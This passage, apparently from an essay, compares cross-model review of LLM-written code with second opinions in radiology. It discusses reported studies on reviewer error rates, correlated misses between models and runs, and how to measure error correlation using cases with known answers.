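Planted errors allow a test of capture-recapture because the number missed is known. The same-model review found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, so 21 were found only by the same-model review and 29 only by GPT-5.4. The formula gives an estimate of 21 × 29 / 35, or about 17, errors missed by both. The actual number was 65, almost four times as many. The correlation between their misses was about 0.31.

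The overlap could be larger for real mistakes. A model instructed to plant an error can presumably recognize, at least partly, that it is an error. An unprompted error may come from false information that a copy of the model would share.

#### Stronger and weaker reviewers

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had two models write and review solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer could not run the program but could rewrite it, and its version was final. The table shows the share of problems solved:

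| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by Codex GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Review by the stronger model greatly improved the weaker model's work, but review by the weaker model made the stronger model's work worse. The stronger model solved three problems only after the weaker model's review and 13 only without it. A hospital that always acted on the second diagnosis would run the same risk if it sent its specialists' cases to a generalist for review. Claude alone also did slightly better than Codex with Claude reviewing, at about half the cost, which fits Geijer and Geijer's advice to start with the right specialist.

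Codex improved when it reviewed its own work, which shows that a second look can help even without a second model. Perhaps many of its first mistakes were slips, which a fresh attempt can fix, and fewer came from a lack of knowledge.

Reviewers can also reject good work. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent (a model that can run programs as well as read them) accepted none of 157 faulty programs but rejected 26 of 143 correct ones. In 168 of the 171 reviews in which the agent used its tools, it ran only its own corrected version of the program. It therefore never tested the original in those reviews, which should have been the equivalent of a biopsy.

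Shen and colleagues found the opposite problem in newer models. In November 2026 they asked Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 to review 90 proposed changes to Django, a toolkit for building websites. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The models could run the code and write their own tests, and the researchers varied how much effort each model put in. At low effort, Opus accepted 67% of the wrong changes. At high effort, Opus accepted 45%, Sonnet 49% and Haiku 51%.

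These rates may be too harsh, since for 32 of the 55 the stricter tests may require more than the original request did. But Shen and colleagues did recheck all 90 labels, including the undisputed ones, because rechecking only the disputed ones could have changed labels only in the reviewers' favour. They changed 11, three from correct to wrong. Hospital arbitration has the bias they avoided, because it reviews only the cases on which readers disagree.

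A second reviewer would catch some of the wrong changes that Opus accepted, but how many depends on how correlated the two reviewers' errors are. If Opus and Sonnet erred independently at high effort, about 22% of the wrong changes would get past both models. With a correlation of 0.5, about 35% would.

### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Models are much easier to study than doctors. Guérin and colleagues had to hide old scans in neuroradiologists' daily work, whereas Shen and colleagues obtained 810 reviews for about $33 in model fees and could repeat the task as often as they liked. Anyone who relies on a cross-model check could give both models a few hundred cases with known answers and measure how correlated their errors are. Kohli's estimate of the effective number of votes stabilized after 200 to 300 items.

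Blinding is also easier in one respect, because a model in a fresh session retains nothing from the last one, whereas radiologists can remember a doubtful film for months. But the model may have learned the answer in training, and hiding the first model's work cannot remove what both models learned there. Shen and colleagues checked whether Opus could reproduce the official corrections to Django from the problem descriptions alone, and found that recalling a correction was associated with accepting wrong changes.

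The largest difference is between a radiologist rereading a scan and a model running again. The radiologists whom Abujudeh and colleagues studied disagreed with themselves about as often as with their colleagues, so a second look at the same scan was a fairly independent reading. A model's second answer is much closer to a copy of its first. Chen found an error correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model, compared with 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. Three answers from a mixed group of three models beat three answers from the best model by 2.7 percentage points on average. Agreement between two runs of a model is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two colleagues, even if the model is as accurate as they are.

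A developer can replace a model within months, whereas a radiologist's habits may last for decades. An error correlation measured on the old model may not apply to the new one. Repeating the measurement takes little work if the correct answers are already known. Otherwise, someone has to establish them, including for cases on which both models agreed.
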